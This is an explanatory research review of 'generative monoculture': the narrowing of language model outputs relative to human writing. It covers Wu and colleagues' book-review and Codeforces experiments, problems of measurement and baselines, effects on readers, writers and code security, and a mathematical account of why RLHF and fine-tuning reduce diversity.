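# Generative monoculture: how alignment narrows the diversity of language model outputs

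## What generative monoculture means and how it is measured

Generative monoculture occurs when a large language model's answers to a given task vary less than the human writing it learned from. Book reviews are the standard example. A novel that divided its readers has both admiring and hostile reviews online, and a model that learned from those reviews could in principle write either kind. But when asked for ten reviews of that novel, the model may write ten that are full of praise. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) named the pattern in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* and looked for it in book reviews and in solutions to programming problems. The revised version, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025), adds a fuller defence of their data.

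### Training and sampling

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they use a very large collection of text to adjust the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given the opening lines of a scathing review, it will probably produce more scathing review.

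Base models are hard to use because they may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore add alignment tuning, which trains the model to follow instructions and fit human preferences. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, on those comparisons. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Wu and colleagues suspect that alignment tuning, especially RLHF, causes much of the narrowing.

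To write anything, the finished model assigns a score s to every possible next token, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, over and over. Temperature, T, controls the conversion. For a token w after the text x:

P(w | x) = exp(s(w | x) / T) / Σ exp(s(w′ | x) / T), summing over all tokens w′

Suppose a model is choosing between two words, with "wonderful" at 80% and "dull" at 20% when T is 1. At T = 2 the split becomes 67 to 33, and at T = 0.5 it becomes 94 to 6. With a second setting, top-p, the software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes p and discards the rest. If p is 0.75 in this example, "wonderful" passes the threshold on its own and "dull" can never appear. How varied a model looks therefore depends partly on these adjustable settings, so a diversity score is hard to interpret unless they are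 reported with it.

### The definition

Wu and colleagues define generative monoculture as an inequality:

Dispersion(h(x) | x ∼ P_gen) < Dispersion(h(x) | x ∼ P_src)

Here P_src is the distribution of human-written source data for a task, and P_gen is the distribution of the model's outputs for the same task. The function h extracts an attribute from a text, such as the sentiment of a review or the algorithm in a program. Dispersion is any measure of how spread out the attribute's values are. Generative monoculture is therefore defined only relative to a task and an attribute. For example, a model's reviews could vary less than human reviews in sentiment but just as much in vocabulary.

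The two distributions can cover a single item or a whole domain. Wu and colleagues call the first case conditional (all reviews of one book) and the second unconditional (all reviews of all books). If a model always praised half the books in a library and always panned the other half, its reviews of any given book would have no variety, yet its pooled reviews would look balanced. The conditional figure is therefore needed to tell whether readers of a controversial novel will see both sides of the argument, while the unconditional one is better for spotting themes that a model overuses or avoids across a domain.

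### From texts to a number

Developers rarely publish their training data, so for source data Wu and colleagues start with human-written texts that a model was probably trained on. They took ten reviews of 300 to 700 words for each of 742 books on Goodreads, a book-review website. They also took 20 correct human solutions to each of 100 easy problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces.

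They then had the model review the same books, ten times each, in independent runs with the same prompt and settings. They used a cut-off on perplexity (roughly, how improbable a text is under a language model) to remove garbled reviews, which would have inflated the measured diversity. For code, they kept sampling until every problem had at least 20 correct solutions.

The next step is to extract attributes from each text. A sentiment classifier marks each review 1 for positive or 0 for negative, and a topic model assigns it one of about 2,000 topics. For programs, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, tags the algorithms and data structures in the code. The last step is to compute dispersion for the human texts and the model's texts and compare the two.

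Which dispersion measure fits depends on the attribute. For categories, Wu and colleagues use entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of texts in each category. Ten reviews that split six positive to four negative have an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two categories. Ten positive reviews have an entropy of 0. Small samples put a ceiling on this. Ten reviews can have a topic entropy of at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, however many themes the book's readers raise between them, so the measured gap in topics may well be smaller than the real one.

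Entropy also doesn't distinguish positive from negative reviews, since ten hostile reviews score 0 just as ten favorable ones do. Wu and colleagues therefore average the sentiment scores for each book and examine how the averages are distributed across all 742 books, which shows whether the model leans positive or negative. As they acknowledge, this distribution is a less reliable measure of how much reviews of the same book differ. If every book had five fully positive and five fully negative reviews, every average would be 0.5 even though opinion on each book was as divided as possible. When the averages cluster near one end of the scale, as they did for the model-written reviews, it is safe to infer that reviews of the same book mostly agree.

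The standard deviation measures dispersion for continuous quantities such as a program's running time. For other attributes, the measure is the mean similarity across all pairs of answers to the same item, and a higher mean indicates lower dispersion. The similarity between two sets of tags is their Jaccard index, the number of shared tags divided by the number of distinct tags across both sets. A program tagged {greedy, sorting} and one tagged {greedy} share one of two distinct tags, so their index is 1/2. Adding a third program tagged {greedy} gives three pairs with indices of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, for a mean of 2/3.

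Wu and colleagues compare prose summaries of the code by turning each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it near texts with related meanings, and taking the cosine of the angle between embeddings. They compare the code itself with a plagiarism detector that looks for overlapping fragments.

### Neighbouring terms

*Algorithmic monoculture* is an older concept that concerns society more than any one model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. If every employer screens applicants with one system, they all make the same mistakes, and an applicant it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere. This could happen even with an algorithm that generates no text. Generative monoculture can occur even when only one person uses a model, for example if the model writes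 monotonous reviews. Both problems occur together if many people use a model with narrow outputs, or several models whose outputs are narrow in the same way.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes *model collapse*, in which models degrade because developers train them on the output of earlier models. Wu and colleagues instead studied models that developers had trained on human-curated data, and found that the output was good but lacked variety.

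*Mode collapse*, the closest of the three, means that a model concentrates its outputs on one or a few typical answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how this arises in reinforcement learning, when a model settles into a small region of possible outputs that scores well on the reward. Anyone who grades the outputs one at a time will miss it, because each is good. Mode collapse concerns how a model distributes probability over its outputs, so one can diagnose it without human texts. Generative monoculture is defined by comparison with human texts, and it can be milder than mode collapse. If human reviews split six to four and a model's reviews split nine to one, the model's reviews are narrower, but they have not collapsed.

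For code, it also matters whether a model loses distinct valid solutions or only wrong ones, a distinction drawn in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026). Suppose a model used to fail half the time and divided its successes evenly between two algorithms. If it now always succeeds and still divides its answers evenly between them, its outputs vary less in correctness, but no useful method has disappeared. Wu and colleagues sensibly account for this by comparing only correct programs, except where accuracy is the attribute being measured.

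### Is Goodreads a fair stand-in?

The inequality refers to the models' training data, which Wu and colleagues did not have, so they used Goodreads reviews as a stand-in. They justify this choice by pointing to Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Meta trained its first Llama model on Common Crawl, whose index includes pages from goodreads.com, and Llama 2, the family behind most of their open-model tests, presumably built on the same collection. The Llama models therefore likely saw Goodreads reviews, but this does not establish how many reviews survived Meta's filtering or what other writing about books the training data included. The argument also does not apply to OpenAI's models. Even the Llama 2 base model covered different topics from the Goodreads sample, a mismatch that Wu and colleagues attribute partly to the use of a stand-in.

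The researchers also tried to control some of the training data directly, by fine-tuning Llama models on 360 reviews of 72 books that came out after October 2023. The fine-tuned base model stayed close to those reviews in sentiment, while the fine-tuned chat model became less positive but remained skewed. This comparison is useful, though 360 reviews are very little text compared with the models' earlier training data.

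Better evidence comes from models whose training data is public. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026; a different Wu) took short snippets from the training text of three open model families, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, and had each model continue the same openings. They measured conditional entropy, the variety in the continuations after accounting for the openings, and expressed it as an effective number of distinguishable continuations. For OLMo, the training text scored about 339, while the model scored 297 when sampling from its full distribution and 219 when always taking the most likely token. The other two families also scored below their training text, so the gap is not just an artefact of a badly chosen proxy for the training data. But the continuations were only two to four tokens long, which makes them weak evidence about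 the diversity of opinions in book reviews.

Another approach uses no human corpus. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compare tuned models with their own base models on identical prompts, arguing that a human corpus introduces confounds such as who wrote it and for whom. They consider their baseline conservative because a base model is already a compressed version of human writing, a view consistent with Wu and Farnia's result. This comparison measures the effect of tuning, not the distance between a model and its human sources.

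### Whose diversity, and of what?

Researchers choose which attributes to measure, as Wu and colleagues admit, and that choice can reverse the conclusion. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that prompting or further training a model for diversity can raise its diversity scores while making it rely even more on teaching practices it already overuses. A cruder problem is that the sentiment classifier labels reviews only as positive or negative, so it gives the same label to a rave and to a favorable review with serious reservations. A model's reviews could therefore be full of reservations and still look uniformly positive.

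The comparison is also odd because it sets reviews by ten Goodreads users, who each chose to read the book and write about it at length, against one assistant's ten answers to the same question. A single critic asked for ten reviews of the same novel would probably write ten that agreed, and nobody would think that a defect in the critic. The comparison makes most sense when a model replaces the crowd, so that thousands of readers who would once have found a range of opinions now ask the same system the same question.

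*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that measured monoculture can depend heavily on the baseline. The paper examines whether different models agree on multiple-choice questions more than they would by chance, but the agreement expected by chance depends on what is assumed about the questions. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and on the other half each succeeds 60% of the time, independently. They still average 80%, but their results match on 76% of questions. The extra 8 percentage points look like monoculture but come entirely from differences in question difficulty.

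When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess agreement in two large collections of test results shrank substantially, and some of it turned slightly negative. The result also depended on which models they compared. The excess seemed to vanish among OpenAI's models alone, because questions they all got right looked easy, but it reappeared when the comparison included more varied models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any agreement. They still judge that some of the monoculture in one of the two collections is real. They advise justifying the baseline in advance and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines.

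None of this tests the variety of a single model's free-form writing, and they note that a suitable baseline of this kind is still missing for that. Human baselines also require the analyst to choose a reference population and a notion of human diversity. For the book reviews, that population is people who post long reviews of popular books on Goodreads.

The Goodreads comparison at least avoids the common mistake of treating similarity that comes from a shared subject as a lack of diversity, because the human reviews share a subject too. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models repeat themselves and one another, partly on the evidence that answers to one prompt had very similar embeddings. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different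 ideas also passed the earlier paper's similarity threshold of 0.8, just because they answered the same prompt. The earlier paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

### Same meaning, different form

Embedding similarity also matches human judgments imperfectly. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, published in November 2026, Qiu, Hu and colleagues asked people to rate how alike 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning, compared with 0.606 for a method that matches answers sentence by sentence. The correlation between embedding similarity and the ratings for form was 0.140, which was not statistically significant.

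They then compared 18 recent models on 25 measures, using 279 open-ended prompts. To put the measures on one scale they computed

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

where the three distances are averages for random pairs of answers, for answers by different models to the same prompt, and for answers by the same model to the same prompt. An N of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and an N of 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs. On embeddings N was 0.905, which looks like near-uniformity. On BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, it was 0.341, and on the stock phrases that open and close an answer it was about 0.1. The models said similar things in different words, with distinct habits of presentation.

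For the code experiments, this is a reason to give the algorithm tags and plagiarism scores more weight than the embeddings of prose summaries. Another reason is that GPT-3.5 wrote all of the summaries, for both human and generated programs.

Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. Generative monoculture concerns variety within one model, where the newer models are mostly worse. The comparison included no human texts, so it doesn't show how far the models now fall short of human writers in variety.

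## The book-review and code experiments, and what narrowing costs or gains

The book-review and code experiments compare models with human writers, though those models are now old. Wu and colleagues compared ten human reviews of each book with up to ten from each model. They chose popular books, each with 1,000 to 2,500 Goodreads reviews, so that the models would probably know them. The plain prompt asked for "a personalized review" and gave no hint that the reviewer should like the book.

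### Book reviews

The main result is the share of books whose average sentiment is between 0.95 and 1.00. Nine positive reviews out of ten average only 0.9, so a book reaches this range only if all its reviews are positive. Human reviews were all positive for 2.8% of the books. Reviews from Llama-2-chat, Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat model, were all positive for 82.1%, and those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 100%. The two OpenAI models' reviews of the same book therefore never varied in sentiment, even at a temperature of 1.2, above OpenAI's default of 1.

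Classifier errors can't explain a gap this large. The classifier was 91.3% accurate on a standard test set. If it misjudged about 9% of reviews at random, it would miss roughly six in ten of the books whose ten reviews were all favorable. The true human figure might then be as high as 7%, still far below 82%. Wu and colleagues also checked whether leaving out short reviews had skewed the human sample, and found that sentiment barely varied with length.

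The generated reviews of each book covered fewer topics, and the mix of topics across all the books changed too. The Llama-based chat models underused a topic whose keywords include "rob", "killed" and "killer". Wu and colleagues suspect that alignment tuning discouraged violent words. But the keywords also include "grace", "nick" and "anna", so "rob" may well be a character's name, and the topic looks like plot summary from thrillers. The overused topics had keywords such as "bestseller", "memoir" and "literary". Perhaps the models wrote less about a book's plot and more about what kind of book it is. The OpenAI models favored somewhat different topics.

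Llama-2-chat also used a smaller vocabulary, with between 18,900 and 33,908 different words depending on the sampling settings, compared with 85,334 in the human reviews. These counts exaggerate the difference, because the models were limited to 500 tokens (roughly 400 words) while human reviews could run to 700 words. Longer texts have room for more names, rare words and typing errors. But the human reviews also had higher entropy in their word distribution, a measure that depends less on length, than reviews by Llama-2-chat or Vicuna, another Llama-based chat model, at every setting.

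The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat produced somewhat more varied sentiment than the 13-billion-parameter version, but still much less varied sentiment than the human reviews. To save time, Wu and colleagues ran the larger model with its parameters stored at lower precision, so the two models differed in precision as well as size.

### Code

For the second experiment, Wu and colleagues compared human solutions to 100 of the easiest Codeforces problems with solutions by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They used 20 correct solutions per problem from each source. To get enough correct solutions from the models, they sampled 100 programs per problem from GPT-4 and 200 from Claude. They tried two open models, CodeLlama and StarCoder, but neither produced usable solutions.

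The plagiarism detector showed the sharpest difference, finding no overlap between human solutions to any of the problems but very high overlap between solutions by the same model. Prose descriptions of the models' programs were also more alike than descriptions of the human ones, and the algorithm tags largely agreed on most problems.

The evidence on algorithms is weaker than the evidence on structure. GPT-3.5 chose the algorithm tags from a list of ten broad families, such as sorting and recursion, plus "Others". When the researchers checked 20 solutions by hand, these tags scored 2.5 out of 3 for accuracy, the lowest of any attribute. The models clearly wrote near-copies of the same program, but how many distinct ideas they left out is less certain.

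GPT-4's programs also passed the tests more than twice as often as the human ones, and its correct programs generally ran faster and used less memory. The human pass rate counts every submission, so a contestant who fails three times before succeeding contributes a success rate of 25%. Claude's correct programs were less efficient than the human ones but about as repetitive as GPT-4's. This rules out the explanation that a model repeats itself because it has found the best program.

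GPT-4's higher accuracy also can't explain the similarity of its solutions, because the comparison leaves out incorrect programs. However, requiring correct programs limited the experiment to easy problems. In a trial on 81 problems, the models solved the easiest ones about half the time and the harder ones less than 10% of the time, so collecting 20 correct answers to hard problems would have cost too much. Easy problems often leave little room for different approaches. One of them asks for two numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide a given prime P. Any prime from 5 upwards leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 or by P − 1, so a program can print those two numbers immediately. Another program might search through pairs until it finds a match, but nothing would be lost if the models never wrote it. The experiment doesn't show whether the models overlook good alternatives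 on problems where the choice of method matters more.

### Newer models and other tasks

These results come from models from 2023 and early 2024, which are far weaker than today's. Later studies cover newer models, but none of those discussed below repeats the original comparison.

Peter and colleagues studied which ideas become less common after tuning. They asked base and tuned models from eight open model families for solutions to climate change, collected 50 answers to each of 64 wordings of the question, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. Tuned models mentioned renewable energy much more often than base models, and mentioned nuclear energy, social and political change, and alternative economic systems less often. Four newer commercial models, including GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku, mentioned nuclear energy more often again but mostly continued the other trends.

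Peter and colleagues describe renewable energy as almost 50 times more likely to appear, which is misleading because their figure of 44.7 is an odds ratio between large tuned models and smaller base models. If a base model mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers, the odds would be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 44.7 gives odds of about 11.2, or a probability of 92%, so renewables would appear 4.6 times as often.

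The pattern recurred in questions about poverty and homelessness. Large tuned models proposed universal basic income and retraining more often than base models did, and reform of landlords' practices or pensions less often. The wording of the prompts may explain some of this. The climate prompts asked for the "best" or "most promising" *concrete* solution, often in a single sentence, and a tuned model that follows instructions closely would tend to name one practical measure and leave out changes to the economic system. But people often ask chatbots for the best solution, and the answers they get would favor the same few measures.

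Peer review is closer to the original book-review task. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 1,000 papers from two machine-learning conferences with 11,000 reviews that five models wrote of the same papers. The models' ratings varied less than the human ones and were more positive, much as with the novels. The ratings were more positive even though the models listed more weaknesses, about 7.0 per review against 5.6 for human reviewers. GPT-5 listed 10.2.

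GPT-5's ratings also agreed with the human reviewers' ratings about as well as the humans' agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5's agreement with the humans was 0.36 at one conference and 0.26 at the other, compared with 0.34 and 0.24 among the humans. The main comparison used one review per paper from each model, so it shows how ratings vary from paper to paper but not whether repeated GPT-5 reviews of the same paper would disagree.

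Switching to another chatbot may not bring much variety either. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each request from every model. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that such scores are high partly because the answers share a subject. But a shared subject can't explain why DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, used several identical phrases to advertise the same phone cases. Across newer models, however, Qiu and colleagues found much less overlap in wording than in meaning.

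*Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers to compare with the models'. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people the same tests of verbal creativity. Individual chatbots did as well as the average person or slightly better on most of the tests, but the chatbots' answers resembled one another more than the people's did.

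### Readers and students

Wu and colleagues worry that students who ask a chatbot for help with an essay may see too little of the available information to form their own opinions. They argue that some opinions could die out if enough people do this.

Chatbots seem to narrow what students see. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Every answer used Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When asked to write about a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list across 100 answers, most often Einstein. Neither choice is a mistake, and the word "famous" makes Einstein an obvious choice. Euclid's proof works well for a student who wants only one, but a student who would have understood a different proof better may never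 learn that it exists.

A much larger study compared chatbots with web search. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, put 155 topics to 27 models using 200 prompt templates, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then computed

D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of claims in each group. D is an effective number of different claims: if 100 claims are equally common, D is 100, and it falls as a few of them dominate. For comparison, they applied the same method to up to 40 top Google results for each topic.

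Every model scored lower than search on diversity. GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, averaged 2,621 against 3,110 for Google, so search was 18.7% more diverse. (University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied, but the correct figure is 15.7%.) The true gap is probably larger, because the sampling method understated the diversity of search. Models gave more varied answers when they had web pages to draw on, and larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

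The losses were also uneven across countries. For five of the eight countries where Wright and colleagues made this comparison, the models' claims reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one. They did not find the reverse for any country. This result is more relevant to the fear about minority opinions than an overall diversity score is, because it shows whose account of events is missing.

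Wright and colleagues found that diversity rose in most model families between late 2022 and 2025, while Qiu and colleagues found that answers from the same model had mostly grown more alike since 2024. Both findings may hold because Wright and colleagues combined answers to 200 different prompts, whereas Qiu and colleagues repeated identical ones. A newer model could vary its answers more across different prompts and still give similar answers each time the same prompt is repeated.

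The comparison with search probably overstates what an individual reader loses, since few people read 40 web pages on a topic. It is more informative about a whole population of readers, who between them click on many different results. More claims are not always better, because some may be false or irrelevant. The studies show that chatbots offer a narrower selection, which makes the loss of minority opinions plausible, but none of them measured what people believed after reading the answers or observed an opinion disappearing.

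### Writers

The evidence of an effect on people is stronger for writing and other creative work. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 results from 19 studies comparing people who worked with and without generative AI, and found that the AI users' work was more alike. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), the conference version, gives an effect size of 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If both groups' results follow bell curves of the same width, the average AI-assisted result is more uniform than about 63% of the unaided ones. The effect is small, but it could add up when millions of people use similar tools.

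The effect was larger for tasks such as proposing improvements to public transport than for very open ones such as listing uses for a paperclip. There were also signs that it persists after people stop using AI and that it appears in published essays and artworks, but Dolan notes that both findings are tentative and rest on few studies.

Prose style seems to converge as well. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies that link AI writing assistance to notable declines in linguistic diversity. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. According to Nature Asia (2026), AI weakened some connections between how people write and who they are, such as the one between pronoun use and extraversion. Others survived, including the one between negative-emotion words and neuroticism.

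It is harder to say how much of this comes from generative monoculture. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't measures the effect of the whole tool, including any tendency to accept the first suggestion. Even a model with varied outputs could make people's writing more alike if they all relied on it in the same way. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Padmakumar and He traced part of the lost diversity in argumentative essays to the model's own lack of variety. That supports the connection but doesn't show how much of the effect in the 19 studies has the same cause.

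### Shared vulnerabilities in software

The last concern is security. Wu and colleagues argue that if programmers at many companies use similar generated code, their products may share vulnerabilities, and an attacker who finds one could exploit it in all of them. There is no direct evidence of this yet. The relevant studies from 2025 and 2026 examine code taken directly from the models, and none traces a flaw into several companies' software.

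The closest evidence comes from *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026), which compared automation scripts that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini wrote in response to identical requests. Every script had exploitable vulnerabilities. Of the 17 types found, nine appeared in code from all three chatbots and 14 in code from at least two. But the same attack won't necessarily work on two programs with the same type of vulnerability. The comparison also lacks scripts by human programmers, who might well make the same types of mistake.

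Generated code is insecure often enough to make the worry reasonable. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) found vulnerabilities, most of them critical or high in severity, in code from all seven models they tested. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites recent studies in which generated code had more security problems than human code, and notes that generated C programs often omit checks for invalid or oversized values. A model that often omits the same check could spread that weakness widely. Copying from insecure examples seems to be less of a problem. In tests for *SoK* (2025), models mostly did not reproduce a vulnerability after being shown it once in someone else's code.

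### When one answer is better

Narrowing is an advantage when some answers are clearly better than others. Users who ask GPT-4 to solve an easy programming problem want a fast program that works, and they lose nothing if the model never offers a slow or broken one. Peter and colleagues similarly point out that a model that makes fewer false or abusive statements will also produce a smaller range of text. Wu and colleagues warn that restoring the full range of human writing could bring back abusive text.

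Narrowing often benefits each user but harms everyone collectively. A programmer gets better code, but many programs may come to share a weakness. Similarly, a writer gets a better story that resembles other people's. Users therefore find the problem hard to notice and have little reason to choose a more varied model.

With book reviews, by contrast, narrowing also hurts the individual reader. The human averages ranged from near 0 to 1, which helped readers tell the books people liked from the ones they didn't. GPT-4 praised all 742 books every time, so its praise didn't help readers choose among them.

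## Why alignment tuning narrows outputs

The best evidence Wu and colleagues have about the cause of the narrowing comes from three related models in the book-review experiment: Meta's Llama 2 base model; Vicuna, which is that base model after supervised fine-tuning; and Llama-2-chat, which is the base model after both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The share of books whose reviews were all positive was 2.8% for human reviewers, 5.9% for the base model, 44.7% for Vicuna, and 82.1% for Llama-2-chat.

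The base model's figure is so close to the human one that most of the narrowing in sentiment must come from something after pretraining. Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF hurts diversity the most, though they also call its role a conjecture. Comparing Vicuna with Llama-2-chat doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because their developers also used different example answers. Vicuna's developers used conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so some of Vicuna's positivity may come indirectly from RLHF. Isolating the effect would require comparing Llama-2-chat with a copy saved just before the RLHF stage.

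The choice of measure also exaggerates the last step, because a single negative review is enough to exclude a book. If every book had the same chance of getting a positive review, the four shares would correspond to about 70% positive reviews for humans, 75% for the base model, 92% for Vicuna and 98% for Llama-2-chat. These figures are rough because books differ, but they suggest that supervised fine-tuning may account for more of the change than RLHF.

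Other evidence on RLHF is also mixed. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the diversity of summaries but made no meaningful difference to diversity in instruction following. The code experiment included no base model, so it can't show which stage of training caused its results.

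### How reward training magnifies a preference

There is a mathematical reason to expect RLHF to narrow outputs. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to some prompt, and π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

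The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the reference, and β sets its weight. The best possible π is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this into r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first part doesn't depend on π. The second is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

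The rewards come from raters' comparisons, which are usually turned into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If a share p of raters prefers answer a to answer b, then r(a) − r(b) = log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write a positive or a negative review of a novel, and 60% of raters prefer the positive one. The odds among raters are then 1.5 to 1. Dividing the reward difference by β raises those odds to the power 1/β. If β is 0.1, they become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so about 98% of the tuned model's reviews will be positive. If β is 1, 60% will be.

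Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result for both RLHF and DPO, and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, if raters split 80–20 between two responses, the trained model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. They point out that even when raters are nearly indifferent between two synonyms, the model will use one of them almost every time.

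Whether following the majority is harmful depends on why raters disagree. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of that may be random error. Following the majority removes mistakes when most raters correctly spot the better answer, but it removes legitimate opinions when raters differ in taste, as they would over a divisive novel.

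Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty because a single weight, β, controls both how varied the outputs are and how close they stay to the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The formula better supports the second explanation, because the model returns to the reference distribution as β grows and converges on whatever scores highest as β shrinks. At the usual settings, the penalty is too weak to preserve much variety.

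Equal rewards don't restore variety either. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of any two answers under the optimum:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If two programs both pass the tests and earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. If the reference model favors one algorithm nine to one, the trained model will too, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore regard collapse as the expected result of optimizing this objective correctly. Reinforcement learning could thus leave an algorithm rare in generated code without having caused that rarity.

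All of this describes the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. No one has shown that the raters behind Llama-2-chat or GPT-4 preferred positive book reviews by any particular margin, but the derivation shows that the margin needn't be large to narrow outputs.

### Raters' taste for the familiar

Raters might also favor conventional answers as such. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, cite psychological findings that people like text more when it is familiar and easy to process. They use an answer's probability under a base model as a measure of familiarity, and write the reward, leaving aside noise, as

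r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's actual merit and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers of equal merit, tuning raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ, much as a lower temperature would. If a base model favors positive reviews three to one and γ is 2, the tuned model will favor them nine to one. This could help explain the book reviews. People's reviews on Goodreads already lean positive, so favorable reviews are more familiar.

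To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the answer that was more probable under a base model more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

That is decent evidence that the bias exists, though two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. The size of the bias's effect is much less certain, because the estimates use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, 0.57 on the per-token scale is equivalent to 0.0057 on the whole-answer scale. With β at 0.1, γ would be about 1.06, which is hardly any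 sharpening.

### Supervised fine-tuning and narrow examples

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to magnify, so how much it narrows the outputs should depend on how varied the example answers are.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" from base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They had another model label features of each story, such as its location and genre. The stories became more varied with model size among the base models, but less varied among the tuned ones. In the team's own training runs, adding fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. The researchers think the examples cover fewer kinds of story than the pretraining text does, and that larger models fit them more closely.

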